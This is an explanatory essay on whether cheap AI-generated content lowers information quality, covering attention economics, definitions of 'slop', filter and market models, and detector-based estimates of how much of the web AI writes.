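# AI-generated content, information quality and how readers filter it

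## Background: more text than anyone can read

A generative AI system writes a thousand-word article in seconds, but a person takes a little over four minutes to read it. That reading time is based on Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2024), which estimates from 190 studies that adults read English non-fiction silently at about 238 words a minute. The reader may not know until the end whether the article was worth reading, and checking a doubtful claim in it takes longer still. This difference in time raises the wider question of whether a large volume of easily made text, images, music and video lowers the quality of the information people get, or whether readers, institutions and platforms can still pick out the useful part.

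Generative AI is software that learns statistical patterns from a very large collection of existing material and produces new material of the same kind on request. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, write by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. They can produce fluent text even when it is false. Related systems make pictures, songs and video clips.

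People complained about having too much to read long before AI-generated content. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave the complaint its best-known form in 1971. He argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, much as rabbits use up lettuce, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." The economics blog Conversable Economist (2015) reprints much of the essay, including this line.

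Simon argued that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient, and he suggested that his friends recalculate the price of their newspaper to include their reading time. If a thousand people read a thousand-word article to the end, they spend a total of seventy hours on it, which is surely more than the author did. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, quotes another of Simon's examples, a foreign office whose teleprinters fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The office replaced them with much faster line printers, but apparently nobody asked whether the officials who received the dispatches, including the minister, could read that much more. Simon held that a new machine or department saves people attention only if it absorbs more information than it produces.

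The supply of American media had already been outgrowing consumption for decades. The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool counted the words that mass media supplied and the words that people consumed from 1960 into the late 1970s. He found that supply grew by 8.8% a year and consumption by 3.3%. *Tracking the Flow of Information into the Home* (Neuman, Park and Panek, 2012) extended the work to 2005 and measured minutes per household instead of words. In 1960, a typical household had 82 minutes of media available for every minute it used. In 2005, it had 884. The ratio grew by about 5.4% a year, almost exactly what Pool's two rates imply.

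The ratio is crude. Much of the increase was cable and satellite television (the typical cable system went from 8 channels to 110), and the number of newspapers per household fell by more than half. Still, a household in 1960 already ignored almost 99% of what it could have watched, heard or read, and by 2005 that share had risen to about 99.9%. An extra million articles that nobody opened would have made no difference to the 2005 household. Neuman and colleagues argue that the method of choosing had changed. People in 1960 could manage with habit and a few familiar labels, but by 2005 they needed search engines and recommendation software to do much of the sorting.

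### What generative AI changed

So the abundance of text is old, but competent-looking writing has recently become much cheaper to produce. The research group Epoch AI measured how fast the price of getting fixed levels of performance from AI models on six tests fell over three years. Depending on the test and the level, the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year; for the original GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell 40-fold a year. The steepest falls were also the most recent, so they may not last. Falling prices probably matter less to the supply of articles than the labor that AI models had already saved. A plausible article that once took a person an afternoon now takes one sentence of instructions, and the model's fee was small compared with that saving from the start.

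An essay on the site of the technology publisher O'Reilly gives an example from research. Its author asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to explore an idea about detecting deceptive intent inside a language model. The agent returned a whole paper, with data from experiments it had really run, p-values, equations, figures and a bibliography of mostly real references. The author calls the paper "pretty bad", but it looked credible and cost almost nothing to produce. The author guesses that a specialist would have needed two or three minutes to see through it, and quite a bit longer to set out its main flaws. This is only one anecdote and the times are guesses, but most readers of most texts are not specialists and would probably need longer.

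Printing caused a milder version of the same problem. When a scribe needed a year to copy a book, its existence was some evidence that somebody thought it worth the labour. Printing removed that evidence, and in 1545 the Swiss scholar Conrad Gessner complained of a "confusing and harmful abundance of books". The first learned journals appeared in 1665. Their editors chose what to print, so readers could rely on the editors' judgement when deciding what to read.

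The effort needed to produce plausible material has fallen a long way, and the effort needed to check it seems to have fallen less. The O'Reilly essay treats the effort of checking as constant, at least for the software bug reports that volunteers now receive in great numbers, but this is too strong as a general claim. A chatbot can look up a reference or summarise a long document, and the essay rates chatbots without advertising above many traditional search engines as search tools. But to learn whether an argument holds, or whether a cited source supports a sentence, somebody still has to repeat part of the work or trust a second machine that may have the same blind spots as the first.

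That changes Simon's calculation. A newspaper article took more of its readers' time than its writer's only because it had so many readers. AI-generated text can take a single reader longer to read than it took someone to produce, so even a private email or a school essay could be a case of overload.

### Slop and AI-generated content

AI-generated content is text, images, audio or video produced entirely or mostly by a generative model. AI-edited text is text that a person wrote and a model then substantially revised. Both terms are neutral, unlike "AI slop", which people often use as if it covered everything a model makes.

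Merriam-Webster chose "slop" as its word of the year (*2025 Word of the Year*, 2025), defining it as low-quality digital content that people produce with artificial intelligence, "usually in quantity". The word meant soft mud in the 1700s, food waste in the 1800s, and later rubbish in general. The editors' examples include absurd videos, junky AI-written books and talking cats, and they add that people found slop annoying and "ate it up".

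By this definition a careful AI-generated summary is not slop. The programmer Simon Willison, who helped to spread the term in May 2024, drew the same boundary with a different test. MINT Research's *AI Slop* recounts his point that much AI-generated content is not slop, in the same way that much promotional email is not spam. Willison calls content slop if someone "mindlessly generated" it and thrust it on a person who had not asked for it. A poor chatbot answer could therefore be slop by the dictionary's test of quality but not by Willison's, because the user requested it. *What's AI Slop?* (Solove, 2026) quotes two law professors, Jessica Silbey and Woodrow Hartzog, who try to combine these considerations. They count an output as slop to the degree that it took little effort to make, puts an unequal burden on recipients and degrades the field it enters.

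There is no agreed definition of "slop". After a meeting of researchers, journalists and company staff at Columbia University in March 2026, Weedon, François and Ponak (2026) reported in *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* that the most persistent disagreements were about definitions and concepts. They fear that "slop" could become a partisan weapon, as "fake news" did after starting as a description of fabricated stories. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) examines ordinary users' own accounts of slop. According to the Institute of Global Politics' summary of the Columbia meeting, Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, warned that synthetic content is not necessarily deceptive and that low-quality content is not necessarily low in harm. The "Shrimp Jesus" picture, which spread on Facebook in 2024, illustrates her point about harm. Hardly anyone could have mistaken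 it for a photograph of a real event, but spam networks posted many such images to gather an audience, and later sent users to scam sites or pages full of advertisements.

Some scholars object to the contempt in the word "slop". In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) list three typical features of slop: it looks more competent than it is, it takes far less effort to make than it would without AI, and people can mass-produce it. But they argue that it meets real demand. For example, many children would enjoy a video of their father dancing in his underwear, and AI can now make one without him having to dance. They add that critics once scorned kitsch and later came to value some of it.

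Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026), in *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, reply that the dancing father video is not slop by Kommers and colleagues' own definition, since one child wanted it and nobody flooded a feed with it. Kommers and colleagues partly answer this objection by allowing that mass-produced slop may still be personal. It is harder to answer the objection that slop supposedly lacks any intention to communicate, while the child who orders the video has a definite joke in mind. Nishal and colleagues also doubt that the demand is authentic, because platforms design their services to keep people consuming. Neither paper measures what anyone learns from slop. People may enjoy a clip that tells them nothing, so its popularity is poor evidence about the quality of information.

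*The social and cultural life of artificial intelligence (AI) slop* (So and Long, 2026) proposes a more radical change. So and Long, who earlier co-wrote *Why Slop Matters*, use the word "slop", in capitals, for a condition rather than a class of objects. The condition holds when AI-generated content has become so common, and so competent on its surface, that people can no longer reliably judge quality and credibility by the signs they used to use. Inspecting one article would not then reveal the problem, because the article's value or harm depends on who made it, who engages with it and why. So and Long therefore study production, reception and effects, and they expect little from software that tries to filter out machine-made material as if it were pollution.

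Their paper is a framework with no new data, but it specifies research that could prove it wrong, including interviews with people who run content farms in Kenya, India, Vietnam and the Philippines, and an analysis of the posts that LinkedIn users mark as slop. Researchers would need to check case by case whether the usual signs have failed, since an employer reading cover letters and a shopper choosing a novel rely on different ones. The proposal is attractive because it puts the reader's judgement at the centre. It also implies, uncomfortably, that good work suffers too, because readers who cannot tell it from the imitation have less reason to open either.

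### Quality, stock, flow and exposure

Information quality means how accurate, relevant, original and checkable material is for the person using it, so a summary that helps a beginner may be worthless to an expert. In work that Weedon and colleagues describe, Chantal Shaib and colleagues asked professional editors to annotate news articles and answers to questions. The editors' judgments of what counted as slop were subjective, but they consistently reflected how useful the information was, how accurate and well framed it was, and how well written the text was. Style and relevance mattered most in news, and accuracy and structure mattered most in answers. The definition of information quality leaves out good prose because fluency is the quality language models produce most easily, and it has become a weak guide to the others.

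Claims about quantity can refer to the stock (everything available at a given moment), the flow (what is newly published in a period) or exposure (what people see or read). Suppose a website holds a million articles, all written by people, and adds ten thousand a month. If AI writes half of the new ones for a year, it accounts for 50% of the flow but only about 5% of the stock. AI's share of what visitors read could be lower than both figures if most visitors arrive through a search engine that ranks the AI articles low, or higher than both if the site's front page favours the newest articles. The tripling of new book releases since language models arrived is a change in flow, and by itself does not measure what people read.

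The evidence on quality therefore bears on three separate questions: whether the average item people make has got worse, whether the average item people read has got worse, and whether readers can still tell good from bad with the time and effort they have. The answers can differ, as they did early on at the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*. In late 2022 its founder, Neil Clarke, began to receive machine-written stories, dozens of them variations on a plot in which three scientists rescue a ruined Earth. Clarke told the journalist Max Read, in an article that Solove quotes, that he could recognise such stories fairly easily, but only by going through thousands of submissions by hand. The average submission had got worse, but the average published story need not have, because Clarke was removing the machine-written ones. He could still tell the difference, but he ran out of time to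 check every submission. In February 2023, when generated stories were on course to equal the legitimate ones in number, he temporarily closed submissions, which shut out human writers as well.

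## Why cheap production could leave readers worse off, and why it might not

The general worry about AI-generated content is that all readers will end up like Neil Clarke at *Clarkesworld*, with more to check than they have time for. It depends on a chain of claims:

1. Plausible material has become very cheap to produce.
2. Finding out whether an item is any good has not become equally cheap.
3. Poor items multiply faster than good ones.
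4. The filters that readers rely on let some of the poor items through.
5. Readers therefore get less value from an hour of reading.

Any of these assumptions could be false, and the conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption about how people choose what to read from everything available.

### Production and evaluation

It is hard to dispute that AI makes text cheap to produce when the text only has to look competent. It saves less on work that is mostly research. A reporter who spends three weeks obtaining a council's accounts saves perhaps a day if a model drafts the article. This is also a good reason to expect poor articles to multiply faster than good ones. Suppose a good article takes 40 hours of research and 10 hours of writing, and a poor one takes only the 10 hours of writing. If a model does all the writing, the good article takes 20% less time and the poor one takes almost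 none. The gap in time saved narrows if models can also do the research, and it could close altogether if they do it reliably.

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin argued about this in *The Economics of Book Slop*, an episode of their podcast. Benzell pointed out that authors who would have written a book anyway can ignore AI, so they should use it only where it improves the book. Fradkin imagined a science-fiction author with one semi-popular novel who can now exploit its popularity with a series of increasingly sloppy sequels. Both expected the average new book to get worse, though Benzell gave a 10% chance that it would improve and Fradkin about 1%.

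How far evaluation has lagged behind production depends on what is being evaluated. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a framework for estimating how much human effort AI-assisted work still needs, separates output that software can check from output that a person must review. A programming agent with a good set of automated tests can find and correct many of its own mistakes. A standard business report may be just as easy to generate, but a person still has to read it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) attributes the early success of chatbots and image generators to how easily people can judge their output. People can surely tell easily whether a picture is pleasing, but it is harder to tell whether it shows something that really happened.

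*VEX-Bench* (2026), a test of how hard AI-written misinformation is to verify, gives rough prices for producing and checking factual articles. Generating a false article with the cheap model Grok-4.1-Fast cost 0.13 cents on average, while having an AI agent fact-check it cost 21.6 cents, about 169 times as much. The ratio is partly due to pricing the checker as a more expensive model than the writer. At $20 an hour, 21.6 cents buys only 39 seconds of a person's time. If such a check were reliable, evaluation would be far cheaper than before language models, though still more expensive than production. But the total cost is the price of a check multiplied by the number of items, and cheap production increases that number.

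Readers may also have to repeat each other's work. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) observes that an author structures an argument once, while every reader who wants to verify it must reconstruct it. An editor whom readers trust can do this once for all of them, but an editor's hours do not grow with the number of submissions. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), a model of how AI changes the demand for labour, describes the effect of that limit. If software can do 20% of the checking and the staff have time for half of the rest, an organisation checks 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of its material. If the volume grows tenfold with the same staff, they can check only a twentieth of the rest, and the total share checked falls to 24%, though the unchecked material is not necessarily bad.

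### What a filter lets through

Few people evaluate everything in full, of course. They use a quick check first, such as a spam folder, a glance at the opening paragraph or a habit of skipping unfamiliar websites. The precision of such a filter is the share of the items it lets through that are good:

precision = s·G / (s·G + f·B)

G is the number of good items, B is the number of poor ones, s is the share of good items that pass the quick check, and f is the share of poor items that pass it.

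Suppose that 100 good items and 900 poor ones arrive, and that a filter passes 90% of the good and 10% of the poor. It lets through 90 of each, so its precision is 50%. If the number of poor items rises to 9,000 and nothing else changes, the filter lets through 90 good items and 900 poor ones, and its precision falls to about 9%. If a reader needs five minutes to judge each item that passes, the time spent per good item rises from 10 minutes to 55. To restore the old precision, the filter would have to pass only 1% of the poor items, a tenth of the former share.

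Even this leaves out the time the quick check takes. At three seconds an item, checking 1,000 items takes 50 minutes, and checking 9,100 takes more than seven and a half hours. A magazine editor who checks that many by hand spends a working day on it before reading anything properly, though software can do the checking instead.

In odds form, the ratio of good to poor items after filtering equals the ratio before filtering multiplied by s/f. If good and poor items both increase tenfold, precision stays the same and the reader has more good items to choose from. Precision falls in the example only because poor items multiply faster than good ones. Because s can't exceed 1, a filter that already passes 90% of the good items must restore precision almost entirely by rejecting more of the poor ones.

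One easy way to do that is to become stricter about everything. An editor who reads only known authors might pass just 0.1% of the 9,000 poor items, but only 30% of the 100 good ones. Precision would rise to 77%, and readers would spend six and a half minutes per good item, less than before the flood. But precision doesn't measure the loss of the other 70 good items, most of which will be by people without a reputation.

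f may also rise, because quick checks rely on surface signs, which language models imitate well. If poor items become more numerous and also twice as likely to pass, precision drops below 5% and finding a good item takes 105 minutes. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical study of discovery by AI, reaches a related conclusion about machines that generate and test their own ideas. When verification takes much more resources than generation, the rate of discovery depends mainly on how many candidates the system can verify.

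### More attempts and a better best

This reasoning applies to a reader who works through whatever passes the filter. A reader who wants only one good novel, or one clear explanation of a tax rule, may be better off, because more attempts raise the quality of the best one.

If the quality of each item is independently and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that all n items fall below some level x is x^n, so the best of them has an expected quality of n/(n + 1). The best of 10 averages 0.91 and the best of 100 averages 0.99, while the typical item stays at 0.5.

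Recorded music went through a similar change. *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2018) describes a fall in the cost of releasing products as "more draws from an urn". Music revenue collapsed after 1999, but recording, promotion and distribution became so much cheaper that the number of new products tripled between 2000 and 2008. How much listeners gained from the extra releases depends on how well investors can predict success. If investors could predict it perfectly, they would already have been releasing the most appealing songs, and every added song would be less appealing than any of those. If they often guess wrong, some of the songs they would once have turned down will be hits.

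Aguiar and Waldfogel fitted a model of demand to sales of digital tracks in 17 countries in 2011 and estimated how appealing each song would have looked to an investor before its release. In the model, tripling the number of songs gave listeners nearly 20 times as much benefit, beyond what they paid, with these imperfect forecasts as it would have if investors could predict success perfectly. They present the model as an illustration, and the figure depends heavily on how unpredictable success is. Still, the result is a strong reason not to assume that the extra items in a larger supply are worthless.

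But listeners had to be able to find the good songs. They evidently could, since new artists and independent labels took growing shares of the best-selling new music. *Digitization and the Quality of New Media Products*, a study of music released between 1980 and 2010, likewise states that more releases help consumers "if they can sift through the offerings". Internet radio and online reviews gave listeners new ways to do this.

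AI-generated books or articles may not resemble those songs. The musicians who came in after 2000 included talented people whom a record company would have rejected. A language model may instead produce many competent works and hardly any great ones, as Benzell and Fradkin suspect. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, therefore allow average quality to fall as the number of books rises. The book at any given percentile is then worse too, but the hundredth-best book may still be better than it used to be.

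Suppose book quality follows a bell curve and the number of books rises from 1,000 to 10,000. The hundredth-best book moves from about 1.28 standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above the average to about 2.33, so the average could fall by a whole standard deviation and the hundredth-best book would still improve slightly. The single best book, however, gets worse if the average falls by more than about 0.6 standard deviations. This may be one reason why Reimers and Waldfogel found no change in the top 100 monthly releases of a category but an improvement in the next thousand.

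The filter example and the urn lead to opposite predictions mainly because they are based on different assumptions about how well readers can rank items. The difference is easy to see on the 0-to-1 scale by comparing a reader who ranks perfectly and reads only the best item with one who cannot rank and picks at random.

| Items available | Expected quality with perfect ranking | Expected quality with no ranking |
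|---|---|---|
| 10 items, each between 0 and 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 100 items, each between 0 and 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| The original 10, plus 90 between 0 and 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.28 |

Adding ninety poor items does no harm to a reader who can rank everything perfectly, but it almost halves the quality that a reader who picks at random can expect. If the ninety items are as good as the originals, the perfect ranker benefits and the random reader is no better or worse off. Search engines, bestseller lists and recommendations from friends fall somewhere between perfect and random, and each added poor item gives an imperfect ranking another chance to put the wrong thing on top.

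Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, put both effects into one economic model. Consumers gain from lower prices, but all of them lose something as the volume of AI-generated content grows, because the clutter makes searching harder. When the model's consumers are not very sensitive to clutter, more AI content always raises total welfare. When they are more sensitive, welfare rises at first and then falls, and at high sensitivity it falls sharply. Zhang and Zhang vary the sensitivity themselves, so their curves don't show which case describes the real world. Their model also makes clutter depend only on volume, but in practice ranking matters a great deal, since an article that a search engine never shows doesn't make searching harder.

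### When good producers leave

Both examples also take the number of good items as given. If readers cannot recognise good work, its producers may stop making it.

Akerlof (1970) explained the mechanism with used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"*. An owner learns by driving whether a car is good or bad (a "lemon"). A buyer cannot tell, so both kinds must sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owner of a good car, who keeps it. The cars still on sale are then worse on average, so buyers offer less, and the owners of fairly good cars withdraw too.

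In Akerlof's example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. But at a price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell. The average quality on offer is therefore p/2, which is worth only three quarters of p to a buyer. This is true at any price, so no cars are sold.

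Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, applies this reasoning to AI-generated content. For Cao, inspecting an item is worthwhile only if the reliability of the inspection, multiplied by the difference in value between careful work and its imitation, exceeds the cost of inspecting. Suppose careful work is worth $10 to an evaluator, an imitation is worth $2, and the reliability of inspection is 0.5 on Cao's scale from 0 to 1. If inspection costs more than $4, the evaluator stops inspecting and pays the average value for everything. That average is $6 if half of the items are careful work, but $2.80 if only a tenth are. At $2.80, a careful producer who needs $5 to break even has to give up, which lowers the average further.

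Cao adds that better models make matters worse, because their output is harder to distinguish from careful human work. This argument conflates how hard the output is to distinguish with how much less valuable it is. Readers do lose if imitations become harder to spot but remain inferior. But if imitations become nearly as valuable as the real thing, an evaluator who stops checking loses very little, and the losers are mainly the displaced producers. Cao would probably reply that society needs the years of learning as well as the output, partly because people need that learning to judge difficult work. That is a reasonable long-term worry, but it is different from readers getting worse articles now.

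Readers also have an advantage over used-car buyers because they read every day and can return to a source that served them well, while most people buy a car only every few years. Akerlof listed institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, professional licences and brand names. He noticed that American chain restaurants tend to be beside highways, where customers are seldom local, since local people know where else to eat. Someone looking for an article through a search engine can similarly choose a familiar newspaper over sources they don't know. Such institutions protect readers quite well, but they do little for new writers without a reputation. These writers might try to prove their quality through effort that imitators would not make, but polished prose is no longer evidence of such effort.

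High stakes can also keep people checking AI-generated content. Cao gives the example of doctors, who still review AI-drafted discharge summaries because a mistake could harm a patient. People are under no comparable pressure to check a recipe or a list of the ten best vacuum cleaners.

### Whether demand sets the limit

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier doubt that extra supply matters much. In their commentary *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), they argue that producing more false and misleading content would make it spread further only if it had been scarce or if people wanted more than they could already find. Neither seems to be the case. Misinformation was already cheap to make and usually free to read, yet the average internet user consumed very little of it. A small, very active group accounted for most of the consumption. These people went looking for it, and they tended to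 be strong partisans or to distrust institutions.

Most people get their news mainly from the same few popular outlets, so a more convincing falsehood on an obscure website never reaches them. People also have limited attention, and generative AI does not give them more. Simon, Altay and Mercier also point out that AI can help reliable publishers. People see far more reliable content than misinformation, so AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable content before the harm outweighed the benefit.

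This argument is persuasive for political news in rich democracies but weaker for slop in general. A partisan who reads a false story often wants that kind of story, but someone who looks up an unusual rash or a replacement boiler part wants a correct answer and has no favourite outlet for the subject. Their demand for good information then leads them to a poor item that resembles it. The argument also does not cover gatekeepers such as teachers, who cannot choose to read only the students whose work is familiar.

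The 2024 elections were an early test, and they went largely as the sceptics expected. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that the large effects many people had predicted did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) adds evidence from Sudan, which is useful because Simon, Altay and Mercier had warned that their evidence came mostly from wealthy democracies. It found few AI deepfakes in Sudanese feeds compared with traditional disinformation, and it puts more blame on the way people consume disinformation, especially their readiness to believe what suits them. But deepfakes would also be rare if the supply had not yet grown, so the low count is weak evidence of how demand would affect a larger supply.

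Psychologists have since continued the argument by debating causes. Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, accept that misinformation shapes which false things people believe, but attribute both those beliefs and behaviour such as refusing a vaccine to deeper problems like polarisation and mistrust. Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, reply that misinformation and these problems worsen each other, and that indirect effects count too. If misinformation increases the mistrust that makes people want it, a larger supply could slowly raise demand.

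Evidence about what people read would help decide between the two positions. If demand limits what gets read, poor AI-generated material should take a roughly constant share of people's time even as its share of new publications rises. This is consistent with a report by Tangermann (2026), *The Economy Has Spoken*, that AI-generated items are flooding CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models, but hardly anyone buys them. If supply matters, people should see more poor material as more is published, especially where they arrive without a familiar source, and they should need more time to find something useful in the categories that grow fastest. Falling incomes for good producers would also support this position, and *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) found that later books with no AI text earned less per title too.

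The flood of AI-generated content could do harm even if the share of reading time stayed constant, because somebody may be working harder to keep it constant, as Clarke did for his subscribers.

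## How much of the web is written with AI

Estimates of the AI-written share of the web run from 10% to 50%, although the main ones all use the same archive. Common Crawl, a non-profit, copies about two billion public web pages roughly once a month and lets anyone analyse the copies. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found signs of AI in 10% of English-language pages and in 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's launch. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated the AI-written share at 24% for pages in all languages. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* put it at 50% for newly published English articles. The three studies counted different things, which explains much of the spread but not all of it.

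### How detectors work

All three studies rely on detectors, which are programs that estimate whether AI wrote or edited a text. Two of them use Open Pangram, a classifier that the AI-detection company Pangram made by further training a small language model published by Meta on 60,000 texts. People wrote some of these texts, AI generated others in full, and the rest were human texts that AI had edited. Open Pangram gives each text a score from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and the user decides what score is high enough to flag a text.

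Such a classifier picks up differences in wording that a reader might not notice. For example, *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that "notably" is 27 times as frequent in AI-edited text as in human text. The amount of editing also affects the score. When Pangram tested texts edited with the writing tool Grammarly, those with only their mistakes fixed scored close to human, and those that Grammarly had made "more detailed" scored higher.

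Binoculars, the other detector that Visokay and colleagues use, needs no examples of AI writing (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024, *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*). A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. AI-generated text consists mostly of words that a similar model would also rate as highly probable, while people choose more surprising words. The usual measure of surprise is log-perplexity, the average of −log(probability) over all the words in the text.

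Surprise alone is misleading if the subject is odd. Hans and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The result had a higher perplexity than the average human text, simply because those words seldom appear together. Binoculars therefore divides by a baseline:

score = log-perplexity / log-cross-perplexity

Cross-perplexity measures how surprising one language model's predictions are to another model on the same text. An odd subject raises both the perplexity and the cross-perplexity, so the ratio between them stays low if a machine wrote the text. The capybara passage scored 0.73, well below the cut-off of 0.901, and Binoculars correctly marked it as AI-generated.

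### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Both methods make mistakes, and two numbers describe how many. Sensitivity is the share of AI texts that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of human texts that it leaves alone, so it equals 1 minus the false positive rate. The flagged pages are a mixture of correct and mistaken flags:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

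Solving this for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) applies it to scientific papers.

The Pew study is a convenient example because it reports an uncorrected share of flagged pages. Open Pangram flagged 10% of its 10,000 pages from July 2026. It had also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which people must have written, so its specificity was about 0.99. If its sensitivity is 0.72, the figure Visokay and colleagues measured on a standard collection of AI-generated English texts, the true share is (0.10 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.72 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.09 / 0.71, or about 12.7%.

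In that example, the detector catches about 913 AI pages, misses about 355 and wrongly flags about 87 human ones. If someone treated every flag as proof, about 9% of their accusations would be false. The estimated total of AI pages can still be roughly right, because correcting it requires only the number of mistakes, not which pages they are on. Pangram warns against using its open models to enforce rules about AI in schools or workplaces.

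But the error rates have to be right for the pages being tested. With a specificity of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the same 10% of flags would imply a true share of only 7.5%. Error rates vary a lot. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's threshold to produce 1% false positives on a test collection, but it flagged 4.5% of real English-only pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. Elazar and Antoniak had similar trouble with a method based on the frequency of certain adjectives. It estimated that AI had written 13.1% of computer science review papers from 2020 to 2022 but only 1.9% of other computer science papers from those years, so they corrected the two groups separately.

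### The share of pages already online

Visokay and colleagues made this correction most carefully. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots made between January 2019 and August 2026, and kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words). They sorted websites into six tiers by PageRank, which scores a site higher when many well-linked sites link to it, then sampled sites within each tier and pages within each site. This gave them enough pages from the few hundred most central sites to draw conclusions about them.

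Open Pangram scored every page, and Binoculars scored the pages containing English. The 30 snapshots from before 2022 supplied the false positive rates, since capable language models were then so rare that almost every flag had to be a mistake. Collections of texts of known origin supplied the sensitivity. Visokay and colleagues combined these data in a Bayesian model, which starts with plausible ranges for the unknown quantities and adjusts them to fit the data. It estimates the AI share and the error rates together, so uncertainty about the detectors' accuracy widens the final range. The model estimates a separate AI share for each combination of language, length, tier and web address ending, then weights each one by its number of pages in the archive.

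An estimated 23.6% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% range from 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

AI text is least common on the most central sites, such as those of WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union, where its estimated share is 11.6%. The share rises to 27.5% in the least central tier. The two lowest tiers, which include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service, hold about 70% of the pages and account for about 79% of the growth in AI text since December 2021. The share is much higher on .com sites (29.5%) than on .org (14.6%), .edu (6.1%) or .gov (5.8%) sites. This pattern is not very surprising, since a small business with no writer on staff has an obvious use for a chatbot when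 it needs a few paragraphs about its services.

The range of 22.9% to 24.4% makes the estimate look more certain than it is. In snapshots from 2022 onward, a rise in flags could mean more AI text or more false positives, and there are no web pages of known authorship to show which. The main model assumes that each detector's performance changed once, after 2021, and then stayed the same. Assuming no change raises the estimate to 27.7% but fits the data much worse. When Visokay and colleagues let specificity drift gradually in a small pilot, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. The data could not show which version was better.

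The result depends mostly on one detector, Open Pangram, because a second detector, Binoculars, was of little help in checking it. Binoculars caught between 34% and 73% of the AI texts in the test collections, but it flagged only 8–13% of the recent web pages that Open Pangram flagged. The best available estimate of the AI-written share is about a quarter, but a true figure in the high teens would not be surprising.

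In a simpler study for Pew, Bestvater and colleagues ran Open Pangram on 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026, and counted every page that scored at least 0.2. Domains ranked in the same order as in the study by Visokay and colleagues, but the shares were much lower. In samples from 2026, Open Pangram flagged 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. The .edu and .gov figures are hardly distinguishable from false positives.

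Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in 35% of web pages whose code gave a publication date after 30 November 2022. Only 10–15% of pages have a publication date in their code, and Pew Research Center cautions in its account of the method that these are not a random subset. It also notes that Dolezal and colleagues found the same 35% for newly published websites, using the Internet Archive. To check the detector, Bestvater and colleagues also ran about 62,000 pages through Pangram's commercial model. The two models agreed on 96% of them, but some of that agreement would occur by chance because neither flags most pages. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement.

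### The share of new articles

Graphite estimated the share of newly published articles that are mostly AI-generated. It selected 55,400 English articles and listicles from Common Crawl, each at least 100 words long and dated between January 2020 and March 2026. It ran each one through three commercial detectors and averaged their results. The AI share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's launch and 48% within two. It was 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026, and it changed little in between.

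The measured detector errors have little effect on the estimate. The detectors wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT, and missed fewer than 2% of the test articles that Graphite generated with three recent models. Correcting for the averages of these rates changes the estimate from 50% to 49.7%. But Graphite did not test articles that a person had rewritten from an AI draft. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* notes that people now use AI to outline, draft and edit, so the boundary between human and AI writing is less clear than Graphite's chart suggests. If publishers now edit their AI drafts more heavily, the share may have levelled off partly because the detectors no longer recognise some of these articles.

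Graphite is a marketing firm that advises companies on attracting visitors through search engines and chatbots. It suspects that the growth stopped because publishers noticed that AI-generated articles do badly in search results. This is a reasonable guess, but Graphite has a commercial interest in it because it sells a more expensive way to attract visitors.

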